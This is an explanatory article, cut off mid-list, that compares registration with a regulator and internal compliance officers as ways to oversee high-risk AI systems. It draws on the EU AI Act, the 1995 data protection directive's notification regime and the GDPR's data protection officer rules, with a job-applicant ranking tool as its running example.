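# Registration with a regulator or internal compliance officers for high-risk AI systems

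## What registration and an internal officer each involve

Governments use registration and internal compliance officers to keep track of risky products and the firms that make them. Under registration, a firm enters itself or its product on a public authority's list. An internal compliance officer is someone the firm appoints, usually because the law requires it, to check from inside that the firm follows the rules. Regulators of food, chemicals, finance and personal data have long relied on one or the other, and lawmakers are now choosing between them for artificial intelligence (AI).

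Suppose a firm is about to sell software that ranks job applicants. The software compares CVs with the job description or with records of past hiring, then gives the recruiter a score for each applicant or a list of the top five. The recruiter can overrule the ranking but in practice starts from it. If past hiring was biased against women or people with disabilities, the ranking may be too. To address this, a legislature can require the firm to register the software with an authority before the first sale, to appoint an employee who records what the software does and checks it, or to do both. The choice affects who outside the firm knows the software exists and whether anyone inside is responsible for looking for bias.

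### The AI systems in question

The ranking tool is a *high-risk AI system*, the European Union AI Act's term for a system that comes under strict duties because of its use. *Annex III* of the Act lists such uses, including school admissions, credit scoring, the sorting of emergency calls and, at point 4(a), recruitment. Classification depends on a system's use rather than its technology. *Employment*, the European Commission's guidance on hiring tools, treats software that ranks candidates for a recruiter as high-risk, but not software that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker who alone sees the result, though the computation may be much the same. A tool that only schedules interviews is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. The duties for the listed systems start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications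 regulator.

The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system (or has someone develop it) and markets it under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses it. Here the software firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Both definitions are in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's text of the Act as it now stands.

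Classification by use works badly for a model that can write code, draft contracts and answer questions on chemistry. The Act has a separate term, *general-purpose AI model*, for a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks (quoted in *Can AI be Auditable?*, 2025). A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Laws usually identify frontier models by the size of the *training run*, the computation that produces a model by using large amounts of data to adjust its internal numbers. Size is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and New York's is ten times higher.

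Computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do. In *AI Model Registries*, the fullest proposal discussed here for a register of frontier models, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) wanted to track it alongside the number of parameters and the amount of training data, because they judged the capability tests of the time too poor to base a legal threshold on. Computing power is also a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

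### Registration, notification and licensing

A *register* is a list kept by a public authority on which certain firms, systems or activities must appear. *Ex-ante registration* is a duty to register before the activity, sale or use begins. In the United States, for example, a food facility that supplies American consumers must give the Food and Drug Administration its name, address, contact details and categories of food. Registration does not in itself require approval.

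*Notification* is looser in that the firm must only tell an authority about an activity, which the authority may or may not put on a list. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to notify the federal government of any model that used more than 10^26 FLOP in training.

A *licence* is permission that an authority must grant before an activity may start. The OECD's principles on licensing, *Licensing and Permitting*, treat it as a tool for significant, irreversible harm that regulators cannot deal with effectively afterwards. The OECD calls licensing a "go or don't go" process and warns that governments use it too readily, sometimes just to collect information. A register can collect information without delaying the sale.

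Under the OECD's test, the ranking tool seems a weak candidate for a licence because an employer can switch it off and run the selection again, though this does little for an applicant who never learns why she was rejected. Frontier models are stronger candidates. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal, considered licences for development and for wide deployment, and defended the development licence because someone could steal or leak a model before its release. Under that licence, a developer might have to show adequate security and assess the risks before a new training run. The proposal conceded that licences for the systems of 2023 could impose a burden disproportionate to those systems' risks.

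McKernon and colleagues left licensing out of their register. They argued that AI safety standards were immature and that a licence would have forced firms to follow rules whose effects nobody understood well. They also denied that the register was a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. Yet their list of what a register could make possible includes licensing, mandatory off-switches and pauses in development. Both positions can be honest, but a developer who reads them together has some reason to see registration as a first step towards stricter regulation.

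Registration and licensing are harder to separate in practice than on paper. REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, requires suppliers to register every substance they make or import above one tonne a year, with toxicological data, and to get special authorisation for substances of high concern. Registration also comes close to licensing wherever an authority can reject an incomplete filing and the firm may not sell until it has filed properly. The difference is whether an official can refuse because a form is missing or because they judge the product too dangerous.

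### The firm, the system and the training run

A register of firms is the simplest to keep because its entries rarely change. In ordinary company registration, for example, a company must name an agent who can accept legal papers, so that anyone who wants to sue it, including the state, knows where to send them. But an official who looks up a software firm in such a register will not learn which of the firm's products ranks job applicants.

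A register of systems or models answers that question but takes more work to maintain, because software changes after release. McKernon and colleagues proposed that developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year and group similar models into families to reduce paperwork. Each entry would cover the developer's identity, the model's size and training data, the computing power, a broad description of the architecture, security, any test results, and monitoring after release.

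Registering the training run involves the authority earliest. Article 2(8) of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's text, exempts research, testing and development until the provider places the system on the market or puts it into service, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. Waiting for release does little harm with the ranking tool, since the software harms nobody until a recruiter uses it on real applicants. A frontier model can do damage before it goes on sale, if a thief copies it or its developer uses it inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines such internal deployment. An authority that registers only models on sale may not know about the model at that point.

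### What a register can and cannot do

The most basic use of a register is to let an authority know which systems exist. An authority that doesn't know about a tool for ranking applicants cannot inspect it, or tell whether ten firms sell such tools or a thousand. Each entry also identifies a firm, so an inspector knows whom to contact when a rejected applicant complains, and the authority knows which firms a new rule binds.

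Outsiders benefit from a register only if they can see it. Journalists, researchers and competitors may then notice what an understaffed authority overlooks, such as a tool on sale that has no entry. The register of frontier models that McKernon and colleagues proposed would serve officials well but do little for the public. They wanted it to be largely confidential because its entries could expose trade secrets or help others build a dangerous model.

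Registration alone doesn't reveal defects. The firm can truthfully file the tool's name, purpose and address while the software marks down every applicant with a career gap, and the entry will look the same as a fair tool's. To find the defect, someone has to run the tool on test applicants and compare the scores. Under the AI Act, for example, the provider of the exempt interview scheduler must still register it in the Act's database, but has to share the written assessment behind the exemption only if a national authority asks for it, according to recital 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union.

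The register may also be incomplete, because filing takes time and may attract further regulation, and the firms with the most to hide have the strongest reasons to stay off it. McKernon and colleagues propose fining developers who fail to register a percentage of their annual turnover, and requiring business customers to verify that a model is registered before they use it. Customers could not lawfully use an unregistered model, so its developer would lose sales. The customer check seems more promising, because the regulator can fine a developer only after discovering the unregistered model.

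### Five features of an internal officer

How much an internal officer can do depends less on their job title than on who appoints them, who can dismiss them, what information they can see, whether they can stop work, and whether they must report outside the firm.

Management normally appoints the officer, which is reasonable because the firm pays the salary and knows the candidates. Dismissal is a harder matter, because the officer will hesitate to delay the ranking tool if the head of sales can remove them for it. A law can reduce this pressure by allowing only the board to dismiss the officer, or by forbidding dismissal as a punishment for doing the job. The officer also needs access to information to check the tool itself and not only the paperwork about it. To find a bias against women, the officer needs the test results, the data behind the scores and the complaints from customers,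 and probably a programmer's help in reading them.

An internal officer's power to stop work can range from a right to advise to a veto. *AI Behind Closed Doors* proposes something close to a veto, but gives it to an oversight board instead of a single officer. The board would have to agree before a company put a new system to work internally, and would then decide who may use it and for what. It could consist of independent outside experts, but the company would still appoint them, so a board with strong powers could still have weak independence.

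The duty to report outside the firm means that the officer's findings reach the state. Without it, a manager can simply ignore a finding that the tool marks down women. The duty gives the firm a reason to act on what the officer finds, but it may also make colleagues more guarded about what they tell the officer.

*Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (2025) proposes an AI officer for Fontys ICT, a Dutch school of information technology, and shows how such a post can arise without a legal requirement. During a pilot, the school found that choosing models, granting access and reviewing compliance needed constant attention, and that its privacy officers could not judge suppliers' technical claims. The new officer would report to the school's leadership and would also be responsible for keeping the school's AI affordable and coordinating its operation. Combining these duties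 is sensible for a small institution, but it means the officer would partly be checking their own decisions.

### Auditors and whistleblowers

An internal officer works alongside the people who build and sell the product. *Internal audit* is a separate team within the firm that checks whether the controls work, including the officer's, and reports to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) recommends this division for AI companies. The staff who build a system manage its risks, specialists in risk and compliance support and challenge them, and internal audit examines the whole arrangement independently of management. Critics in other industries complain that internal auditors arrive too late and side with the managers they should monitor. The paper replies that neither fault is inherent in internal audit, but that companies should take the complaint seriously.

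An *external auditor* comes from another organisation. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) would bar anyone with a conflict of interest with the audited company or department, which rules out the firm's own officer. Because outside auditors may lack context and firms may hesitate to show them sensitive material, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* treats them as a complement to internal audit, not a replacement. *Can AI be Auditable?* would use the law to give auditors access to proprietary information about data and models, and the means to publish their findings.

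AI developers have so far promised external review more readily than internal checks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety commitments of twelve companies. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit, and the highest score was Microsoft's 50%. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, scored 90% on external audit, and Anthropic scored 75%. The grades measure written promises, and a company may well have an audit team that its framework doesn't mention.

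A *whistleblower* is someone, often an employee, who takes evidence of wrongdoing to an authority or the press on their own initiative. A law can therefore protect whistleblowers from retaliation but cannot ensure that one comes forward. If a firm ignores a compliance officer's serious finding, and the officer has no duty or right to report it outside the firm, the officer has to become a whistleblower to bring it to outside attention.

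### Four possible regimes

A legislature can combine the two devices in four ways. For the ranking tool they work out as follows.

| Regime | What the firm must do | Does an authority know of the tool before the sale? | Must someone inside check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register only | File an entry | Yes | No |
| Officer only | Appoint an officer | Not unless it asks or the officer reports | Yes |
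| Officer as a substitute for registration | File an entry or appoint an officer | Only if the firm files | Only if the firm appoints |
| Both | File an entry and appoint an officer | Yes | Yes |

A firm that appoints an officer is in much the same position under "officer only" as under substitution, but its reason for the appointment differs. Under substitution, which the EU's 1995 data protection directive allowed for notification, the firm appoints an officer to avoid filing. A more tedious form makes this option more attractive, and a firm that cares only about the form will want the weakest officer the law accepts. A law that offers this exchange therefore has to specify the five features carefully. Under the combined regime, the firm pays for both registration and an officer, but the register entry can name the officer, so an inspector handling a rejected applicant's complaint knows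 whom to ask for the test results.

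## Notification under the 1995 European data protection directive

The European Union's *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995) required member states to make organisations notify a public authority before processing personal data by computer. It also allowed states to waive this requirement for organisations that appointed an independent officer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018 and ended the general duty to notify, which opponents of AI registers can cite as a precedent. The strength of that precedent depends on why notification disappointed and whether it did so everywhere.

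A directive sets a result and leaves each member state to write its own law, so notification systems differed from country to country, but they shared the same basic terms. The *controller* is the organisation that decides the purposes and means of handling personal data, and *processing* covers almost anything done with the data, from collecting to deleting it. For the ranking tool, the employer is the controller because it decides to score its applicants. The firm that wrote the software would normally have filed no notification, no matter how many employers bought it.

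### The duty to notify and the ways out of it

Article 18(1) required the controller to notify the national data protection authority before starting any automatic processing. One notification could cover a set of operations with a single purpose or several related ones, so recruitment and marketing might need separate filings. Under Article 19 the controller had to give:

- its name and address;
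- the purpose of the processing;
- the categories of people and of data;
- the likely recipients;
- any planned transfers outside the EU;
- a general description of its security measures.

An employer that used software to rank job applicants would have written something like "recruitment", "applicants" and "CVs" on the notification form, and named the agency that received copies. The directive's minimum list of contents for a notification did not include how the software scored people or whether anyone had tested it. A rejected applicant could in some cases ask the employer for the logic of the scoring under Article 12, but neither the authority nor the public would have found it on the form.

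The authority had to keep a register of the notified processing, and anyone could inspect it except for the security description (Article 21). If a state waived notification, the controller or another appointed body still had to give the same information to anyone who asked.

Article 18(2) set out the main grounds for waiving notification. A state could exempt categories of processing that were unlikely to harm people's rights, provided it specified the purposes, the data, the recipients and the storage period. It could also exempt a controller that appointed a "personal data protection official". This official had to ensure "in an independent manner" that the controller applied the law internally, and keep the register of processing that the authority would otherwise have kept. Recital 49 added that the official could be an employee or an outsider, but had to be able to work in complete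 independence. The directive did not specify who could dismiss the official, what they could see or whether they could stop any processing, so the official's value as a substitute for notification depended heavily on national law.

Article 20 required member states to identify processing operations likely to present specific risks and to have them examined before they began, a procedure known as *prior checking*. Recital 53 gave the example of processing that could exclude people from a right, a benefit or a contract. That description fits a tool for rejecting job applicants. The authority could do the check itself or leave it to the internal official, who had to consult the authority in cases of doubt. National law could let the authority respond with an opinion or an authorisation, and an authorisation amounted to a licence. The drafters expected very few operations to need prior checking.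 For everything else, recital 52 treated verification after the fact as generally sufficient.

### National versions

In January 2004 the Article 29 Working Party, the advisory body of national data protection authorities that the directive had created, sent out a questionnaire on how notification worked. It used the answers in its *Bericht der Artikel-29-Datenschutzgruppe über die Pflicht zur Meldung bei den nationalen Kontrollstellen* (2005), usually cited as WP 106. No member state applied the duty to notify without exceptions. The Dutch exemptions included payrolls, subscriptions, visitor logs, school transport, rights to burial plots and data on job applicants, so an ordinary Dutch employer might not have had to notify the regulator of its recruitment files.

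According to the Article 29 Working Party, the directive's provision on internal data protection officers closely followed German law. In 2005, Germany required every public body, and any private body with more than four employees working on personal data, to appoint an officer, rather than letting them choose between appointing one and notifying the authority. By 2012 the threshold for private bodies was ten people permanently employed in automated processing. Appointing an officer removed the need to notify. If the officer and the board disagreed, the officer could ask the authority for support, but the board remained responsible for the decision.

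France first required controllers to declare their data processing to its authority, the CNIL, and then made declarations easier to avoid. By 2005 the CNIL had issued 39 standards that exempted common types of processing from declaration or simplified the procedure, including for staff canteens, telephone bills and door-entry systems. In 2004 an amendment to Article 22 of the French data protection law introduced an internal officer, called a *correspondant*. A controller that appointed one and told the CNIL who it was no longer had to make ordinary declarations, but still needed authorisation for riskier processing and was not exempt where data were to leave the EU. The *correspondant* kept a list of processing that anyone could ask to see, could take difficulties to the CNIL, and was protected from punishment by the employer for doing the job. The French law thus provided for independence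 and a route outside the firm, two features of an effective internal officer that the directive had left vague.

The United Kingdom had no such officers and relied on a register. Under its Data Protection Act 1998, a controller made one entry for the whole organisation, listed its purposes there and renewed the entry every year for a fee. The register was therefore closer to a list of firms than to a list of systems. Firms that processed data only for staff administration, their own marketing and their accounts did not have to register, and neither did some charities and small clubs. From 2009 the fee was £35 for most controllers and £500 for large ones. The register also raised money, and after the GDPR abolished notification, the country kept an annual data protection fee and a public register of those who paid it.

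Italy turned the directive's logic round. From 1997 to 2003 its authority, the Garante, had collected notifications and requests for authorisation, and the Italian parliament used this experience to write a short list of processing that controllers had to notify. Everything else was exempt. The list in the 2003 code included:

- genetic, biometric and location data;
- certain health data, for instance on infectious diseases and organ transplants;
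- electronic profiling of people's personality or consumption;
- sensitive data in databases that recruiters kept on behalf of others;
- databases on creditworthiness and fraud.

Filing was electronic, and the public could search the register online. The Garante could add to the list as technology changed, and in March 2004 it removed some harmless cases, such as a doctor's unsystematic use of genetic data. A controller outside the list still had to give the same information to anyone who asked. Recruitment and credit also appear in the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which makes the Italian register a closer precedent for today's AI registers than the general duty that the GDPR abolished.

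### What the filings were worth

The overwhelming majority of member states told the Article 29 Working Party that they valued notification. They said that people could consult the register and use it as the basis for a complaint, that filling in the form made controllers think about their duties, and that notification helped authorities keep track of data processing in their country and decide where to inspect. But these answers came from the bodies that ran the system, and the Working Party's report contained little evidence that the public used the registers. The European Commission had already found in its first review of the directive that people were not sufficiently aware of the registers.

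The German authorities gave a far bleaker account in the same report. Members of the public consulted the federal commissioner's register less than once a year, and no consultation ever led to a further question or a newspaper article. The authorities' own staff rarely used the register more than once, if at all. About 99% of the information was predictable from the organisation's line of work, and most of the surprises were typing errors or misunderstandings. Correcting them took time that nobody thought was well spent. The registers were also incomplete, and no one could tell whether 10% or 50% of the processing was missing. When officials needed precise information, they asked the controller, who had a legal duty to answer.

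Controllers never reported processing that was unlawful or doubtful. This did not surprise the German authorities, since the law did not force anyone to incriminate themselves. The Swedish government had reached a similar conclusion about its own system. From 1973, anyone in Sweden who kept a computerised file of personal data had to notify the authority and obtain a licence, but the government believed that those who followed these formalities were the same people who followed the substantive rules most strictly. The filings gave the authority a poor basis for supervision, and individuals could not learn from them which files they were in. Sweden's 1998 law dropped the general system, kept prior checks for especially risky processing, and exempted many controllers if they kept their own list of what they would otherwise have notified.

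Neither account is neutral. German officials disliked keeping the registers and were glad to see them go. The registers covered mainly public bodies, along with a few trades such as credit reference agencies and market research, while most private firms had to inform people individually instead. A register of government files was bound to hold little of interest when the agency's name made each file's purpose obvious. The complaint about self-incrimination, however, applies to any organisation that has to file.

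The Article 29 Working Party returned to the question at the Commission's request in its *Advice paper on notification* (2011), which drew on information from 25 authorities. The paper found that authorities used the filings most often for inspections and audits, for contacting controllers and for informing individuals. The purposes of processing and the categories of data were the most useful entries, and some authorities considered the description of security the least useful. Six authorities found all of the information useful and four found none useful. Many kept no statistics on how often anyone consulted the register, and those that did could not separate visits by the public from visits by their own staff. In two countries the public had no direct access to the register.

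Some authorities also had a financial reason to support notification. Eight countries charged fees of between €23.29 and €598.86. For the authorities that received this income, it made up between 1.2% and 100% of their budgets. An authority funded entirely by notification fees can hardly be impartial about whether notification works, although the fees also pay for inspections that might not otherwise happen.

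By 2011 the Article 29 Working Party no longer considered the register useful to individuals, who it thought would learn more from the organisation's own privacy notice. It still considered the register useful to the authorities as a record of whom they regulated. It also thought that filling in the form made a company examine what data it held, although many companies then forgot about the form until something significant changed or the entry came up for renewal. The authorities preferred a reform close to the Italian model, with a common European list of risky processing and fuller, more specific filings from the organisations that carried it out. Most did not want a compulsory basic register of everyone who processed data.

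### Did officers do better?

In 2005, five countries accepted an officer in place of notification: Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Luxembourg and France. The Article 29 Working Party reported that these countries found officers useful for reducing notifications and making controllers aware of their duties. Six years later it went further, writing that officers had ensured greater compliance and made supervision easier. It gave no measurements to support either claim.

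Some data protection officers were fairly senior, with real responsibility and access to the board, while others were junior employees with no real influence. The Article 29 Working Party wanted common criteria for appointment and safeguards for independence, but doubted that appointing an officer should be compulsory. It preferred strong incentives to appoint one, including a complete exemption from notification.

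If a firm with an officer files nothing under that exemption, the authority may not know that the firm is relying on it, or whom to call. The Working Party suggested a register of officers, or access on request to the officer's inventory of processing. It also warned that authorities could have an incomplete view of the processing in their country if firms with officers did not have to notify even risky processing. France had already dealt with part of this problem by making controllers notify the CNIL of the appointment of a *correspondant*. The CNIL therefore knew which firms had one, but had to ask for details of what they did with data.

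The exemption was probably a weak incentive to appoint an officer. Businesses told the Commission that a new notification cost them about €200 in administrative work, and a firm with a handful of filings would not hire an independent official to save that amount. Appointing one for the exemption made sense for a large organisation with many separate filings, or for one that wanted an officer anyway. German law required an officer regardless, but officers in the other countries may therefore have been concentrated in firms that already took data protection seriously. The Swedes had noticed the same bias among the people who filed, and it makes the reported success of voluntary officers hard to interpret.

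The best-known comparison of privacy work inside firms is *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley. They interviewed corporate privacy leaders, chosen for their reputation in the field, along with regulators and other specialists, in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. In Germany and the United States, they found privacy officers who held senior positions and had a say in how the business developed its products. In France and Spain, privacy work tended to focus more on meeting the authority's formal requirements, including registration.

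This contrast fits the view that filings draw a firm's attention to paperwork while an officer draws it to the product. The American result fits less well, because the United States had neither a general duty to notify nor a general duty to appoint an officer. Bamberger and Mulligan put more weight on active regulators and broadly worded rules, which left firms to work out what protection required. Germany also had decades of experience with officers, and works councils that could press employers about staff data. Interviews with leading firms show what a good privacy office looks like in each country, but not how the average firm behaved or whether people's data were any safer. The study gives reason to doubt that registration alone builds expertise inside a firm, but it cannot isolate the effect of replacing registration with an officer.

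### The Commission's cost estimate

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2012), which accompanied the proposal for the GDPR, made the official case for abolishing notification. It estimated that notification imposed an administrative burden of about €130 million a year across the EU. This figure uses businesses' estimate of €200 for each new notification and excludes the fees that some authorities charged. The Commission estimated administrative burdens with the Standard Cost Model, which multiplies the cost of performing a required task once by the number of times firms perform it. At €200 each, €130 million implies roughly 650,000 new notifications a year.

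The unit cost may be too high, since it came from companies that wanted the duty abolished, but the total also omits fees and other costs, so the full expense may have been larger. Even so, notification was a small part of the directive's whole administrative burden, which the Commission put at about €5.3 billion a year; €130 million is about 2.5% of that. The Commission also said twice that notification was by far not the most important part of the economic effect of differing national laws.

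In its worked example, a chain with shops in 15 member states has to notify in ten of them. It pays a local lawyer in each of the ten for four hours at €250 an hour, which comes to €10,000 altogether, plus a total of €2,475 in fees. Four fifths of the bill is for finding out what each country requires. A single European form, which the authorities had asked for in 2011, would have removed much of that cost without ending notification.

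The European Commission wrote only briefly about benefits, saying that the existing arrangements imposed costs "without delivering any clear corresponding benefit in terms of data protection". This follows a description of how exemptions and fees varied between countries, so the Commission was criticising those differences as much as notification itself. It cited businesses that had called the system bureaucratic in its consultation, and the authorities' agreement that the system needed simplifying. It did not compare breaches or complaints in countries with broad and narrow duties to notify. The authorities it cited had recommended keeping notification for risky processing, which is hard to reconcile with the view that notification had no benefit at all.

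### What the GDPR's drafters concluded

Recital 89 of the GDPR, which explains the abolition, criticises notification more cautiously than the Commission had. It states that the general duty imposed administrative and financial burdens but "did not in all cases contribute to improving the protection of personal data", which allows that it may have done so in some cases. The recital calls for replacing "indiscriminate" general notification with procedures that focus on processing likely to create a high risk.

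The GDPR nevertheless went further than the authorities had advised. It kept the idea of a public list, since Article 35(4) requires each national authority to publish the kinds of processing that need an impact assessment, but controllers do not have to notify the authority of processing on that list. They assess the risks themselves, and must consult the authority beforehand only if the assessment shows a high risk that their own measures would not reduce. Controllers must also keep their own records of processing, and some must appoint a data protection officer. The GDPR thus abandoned the register for risky processing as well as for routine processing such as payrolls, although the criticism in the recital covers only indiscriminate notification. Cost and the wish for uniform rules may explain that step, but the evidence on general notification does not justify it.

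### How far the precedent reaches AI

The directive applied to almost any use of a computer to handle information about people. The Commission observed that by 2012 hardly any business transaction took place without information technology, so a duty written for the databases of the early 1990s had spread to the whole economy. AI registers cover selected uses, such as hiring and credit, or models above a compute threshold. An authority can read a few thousand entries about hiring tools, but not hundreds of thousands of new notifications a year, most of them about customers and staff. The strongest complaint against notification, that nearly every entry was predictable and nobody looked at it, is therefore much weaker against a selective AI register.

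Under the directive, each employer would have filed a description of its own recruitment. If five hundred employers had used the same faulty ranking tool, they would have produced five hundred similar entries, none of which had to name the software. If the provider registered the tool once instead, an inspector could see the common source. The register would also be much easier to keep accurate, since the provider knows the product better than its customers do.

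A shorter list still requires someone to define the risky uses and revise the definitions, as the Garante had to do within a year of Italy's new code. The authorities also warned in 2011 that organisations left off a list might conclude that they did not need to prove their compliance. A firm whose AI tool falls just outside the high-risk category could easily conclude the same, and firms have an incentive to describe their tools so that they fall outside it.

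The German and Swedish experience with honest reporting applies almost unchanged to AI, since a shorter register gives a provider no more reason to report its own tool's bias. German officials could manage without their registers because they had the power to demand answers and usually knew whom to ask. They could assume that a town council held data on its residents and a bank on its customers, but it is much harder to tell which of a country's software firms sells a product that ranks job applicants.

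## The data protection officer under the GDPR

The GDPR relies mainly on records and risk assessments that firms keep internally, rather than on general notification. In some organisations a data protection officer (DPO) must advise on this work and check that the organisation does it.

### One project, from the record to the regulator

Suppose a retail chain buys the ranking tool to sort applicants for its shops. It must first enter this use in its record under Article 30. The entry gives the purpose, the categories of people and data, the recipients, any transfers outside the EU and, where possible, the deletion periods and security measures. The old notification form required nearly the same information, and the entry will again consist mostly of terms such as "recruitment", "applicants" and "CVs". Unlike the old public register, the record is open only to the authority.

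Firms with fewer than 250 employees are exempt from keeping a record of their data processing only when the processing is occasional. A ten-person firm with a payroll therefore still needs a record.

The *data protection impact assessment* in Article 35 takes far more work. A firm must complete it before starting any processing likely to create a high risk. The GDPR's examples include systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions that significantly affect them. The chain would probably still need an assessment if its recruiters made the decisions. In its 2017 guidelines, the Article 29 Working Party listed nine warning signs, including scoring people and using technology in innovative ways, and advised that any two would usually call for an assessment. The chain would then have to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess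 the risks to applicants and set out how it will reduce them. If it has a DPO, it must ask for the DPO's advice.

Suppose a trial run shows that the tool marks down applicants with career gaps, most of them women. The chain has the supplier remove career gaps from the criteria and tells recruiters to read the lowest-ranked CVs too. As the authorities interpret Article 36, the chain must consult them only if a high risk would remain after such measures. The chain decides that no high risk would remain, files the assessment and starts using the tool.

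| Step | What the chain does | When the authority learns of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Record (Article 30) | Adds an entry for recruitment | If it asks for the record |
| Impact assessment (Article 35) | Assesses the risks before use | If it asks for the assessment |
| Consultation (Article 36) | Sends in the assessment if it thinks a high risk remains | Before use, but only in this case |
| Use | Ranks applicants | After a complaint or during an inspection |

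If the chain had consulted the authority, the authority would have had eight weeks to give written advice, or fourteen for a complex project, and could have banned the processing. Consultation is therefore similar to applying for a licence, except that the firm decides whether it needs to apply. A firm that declares its safeguards sufficient can start at once and avoid the delay and possible ban it would face if it admitted to a high remaining risk. The authority can fine a firm that fails to consult up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but only if it discovers the project.

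That may take a long time. The German authorities hardly get round to inspections on their own initiative because complaints have risen so steadily, according to *Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten*, a report on the news site netzpolitik.org. The GDPR's duty to report data breaches would not expose the problem either, because it covers lost, stolen or leaked data, not biased rankings. The authority would probably depend on a complaint, and a rejected applicant who has never seen her score has little reason to make one.

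The GDPR puts its duties on the controller and on any *processor* that handles data on the controller's behalf, so a firm that only sells software may have none. In the Council of the EU's *Comments from MS on Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), Germany's government called this arrangement insufficient because small companies are responsible for products whose settings they often cannot control. It conceded that making manufacturers responsible might go too far for the current reform and proposed, as a first step, that processors share the duty to build data protection into their services.

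### Which organisations need an officer

Article 37 requires a DPO in three cases:

- public authorities, apart from courts acting in their judicial capacity;
- organisations whose core activities require regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale;
- organisations whose core activities consist of handling sensitive data or criminal records on a large scale.

The word "core" excludes much of what an ordinary company does. The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines on DPOs treated paying staff and running IT support as ancillary to a firm's business, and recruiting shop assistants seems ancillary too. The retail chain may need a DPO because it tracks its customers through a loyalty scheme, but probably not because it ranks applicants. The GDPR can therefore require an impact assessment of the tool without requiring anyone independent to advise on it.

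Member states can require a DPO in more cases than the GDPR does. German law requires one wherever at least twenty people regularly work with automated processing of personal data, as Haufe's *Datenschutzreform der Koalition*, an analysis by a German legal publisher, explains. It also requires one at a firm of any size if any of its processing needs an impact assessment. In Germany, the chain could therefore have to appoint an officer because of the ranking tool alone.

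The DPO can be an employee or an outside contractor, and a group of companies can share one. The organisation must publish the DPO's contact details and send them to the national authority. The authorities therefore have a list of officers, as the Working Party suggested in 2011, but no longer have a list of processing operations.

### How independent the officer is

The employer chooses the DPO, but Article 38 limits what it can do afterwards. The employer must involve the officer in good time in every matter concerning personal data, and provide the necessary resources and access to data and systems. It may not tell the officer how to carry out their tasks, or dismiss or penalise them for performing those tasks. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

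These rules protect an officer who objects to the ranking tool from an openly retaliatory dismissal, but employers can usually find another reason. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with such a case in *Leistritz* (C-534/20) in June 2022. Leistritz, an engineering company, employed a woman as both head of its legal team and DPO. Less than six months after appointing her DPO, it gave her notice, explaining that it was outsourcing its legal work and data protection. German law allows an employer to dismiss a compulsory DPO only for *just cause*, meaning something serious enough to justify dismissal without notice, and a reorganisation does not normally qualify. The company argued that this restriction went further than the GDPR permits.

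The Court held that the GDPR prohibits only dismissals connected with the DPO's tasks. Member states may add stronger protection as long as it does not undermine the regulation's aims, for example by preventing the dismissal of an officer who lacks the required skills or fails to do the job. Germany's Federal Labour Court then ruled that the dismissal was void. In a country that relies on the GDPR alone, the same officer would have had to show that the reorganisation was a pretext, which is hard to prove without access to the board's discussions.

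Employers may also give the DPO other work, provided it causes no conflict of interest. In *X-FAB Dresden* (C-453/21), decided in February 2023, the DPO of a semiconductor group also chaired the works council, the body that represents employees. At the request of the data protection authority in Thuringia, the companies removed him as DPO, and he sued. The Court of Justice held that a conflict exists if the officer's other duties involve deciding the purposes and methods of processing personal data, and left the facts to the national courts. The Federal Labour Court then found the two posts incompatible, because a works council decides which employee data to request from the employer and how to use it, and a DPO who chaired the council would have to check those decisions.

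A more common problem is a DPO who is also a manager. In September 2022 the Berlin data protection authority announced a fine of €525,000, not yet final, against a subsidiary of an online retail group. The subsidiary's DPO was also managing director of two group companies that handled customer service and orders on its behalf, so he was supervising work he directed. The authority had warned the subsidiary in 2021 and found the same arrangement when it checked again.

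The Working Party's guidelines give further examples of conflicting posts, including chief executive and head of marketing, human resources or IT. The rule is sensible, but it excludes many of the people with the most influence over how a company uses data, so the DPO has to persuade them.

The DPO must rely on persuasion because the officer cannot stop the organisation from acting. Under Article 39 the DPO informs and advises the organisation, monitors compliance, trains staff, advises on impact assessments and acts as the authority's contact. The head of personnel at the retail chain can read the DPO's objection to the ranking tool and switch the tool on the same afternoon. The guidelines recommend that the organisation record its reasons for rejecting the advice, so that an inspector at least has a record to examine. They also state that the organisation, not the DPO, is liable for breaches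 of the GDPR, whereas some financial regulators can penalise a compliance officer personally.

An officer whose advice the firm ignores may consult the authority, and under the guidelines professional secrecy does not prevent this. But the GDPR does not require the officer to report a breach, and an employee who expects to stay at the firm for years will hesitate to contact the authority when doing so is optional.

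### What the authorities found

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities and replaced the Article 29 Working Party in 2018, chose DPOs as the subject of its 2023 coordinated enforcement exercise. Twenty-five authorities used a common questionnaire for organisations and their DPOs, some only to gather facts and others to open or support formal investigations. The EDPB published the results, based on more than 17,000 responses, in *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (January 2024).

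Most of the DPOs who responded gave a favourable account. They reported that they had the skills they needed and received regular training, that nobody told them how to do their job, and that their organisations consulted them and generally followed their advice. The authorities nevertheless found recurring problems:

- some organisations had not appointed a DPO although the law required one;
- some DPOs had too little time, money or staff, or too little expertise and training;
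- some employers had not given the DPO all the tasks in the GDPR;
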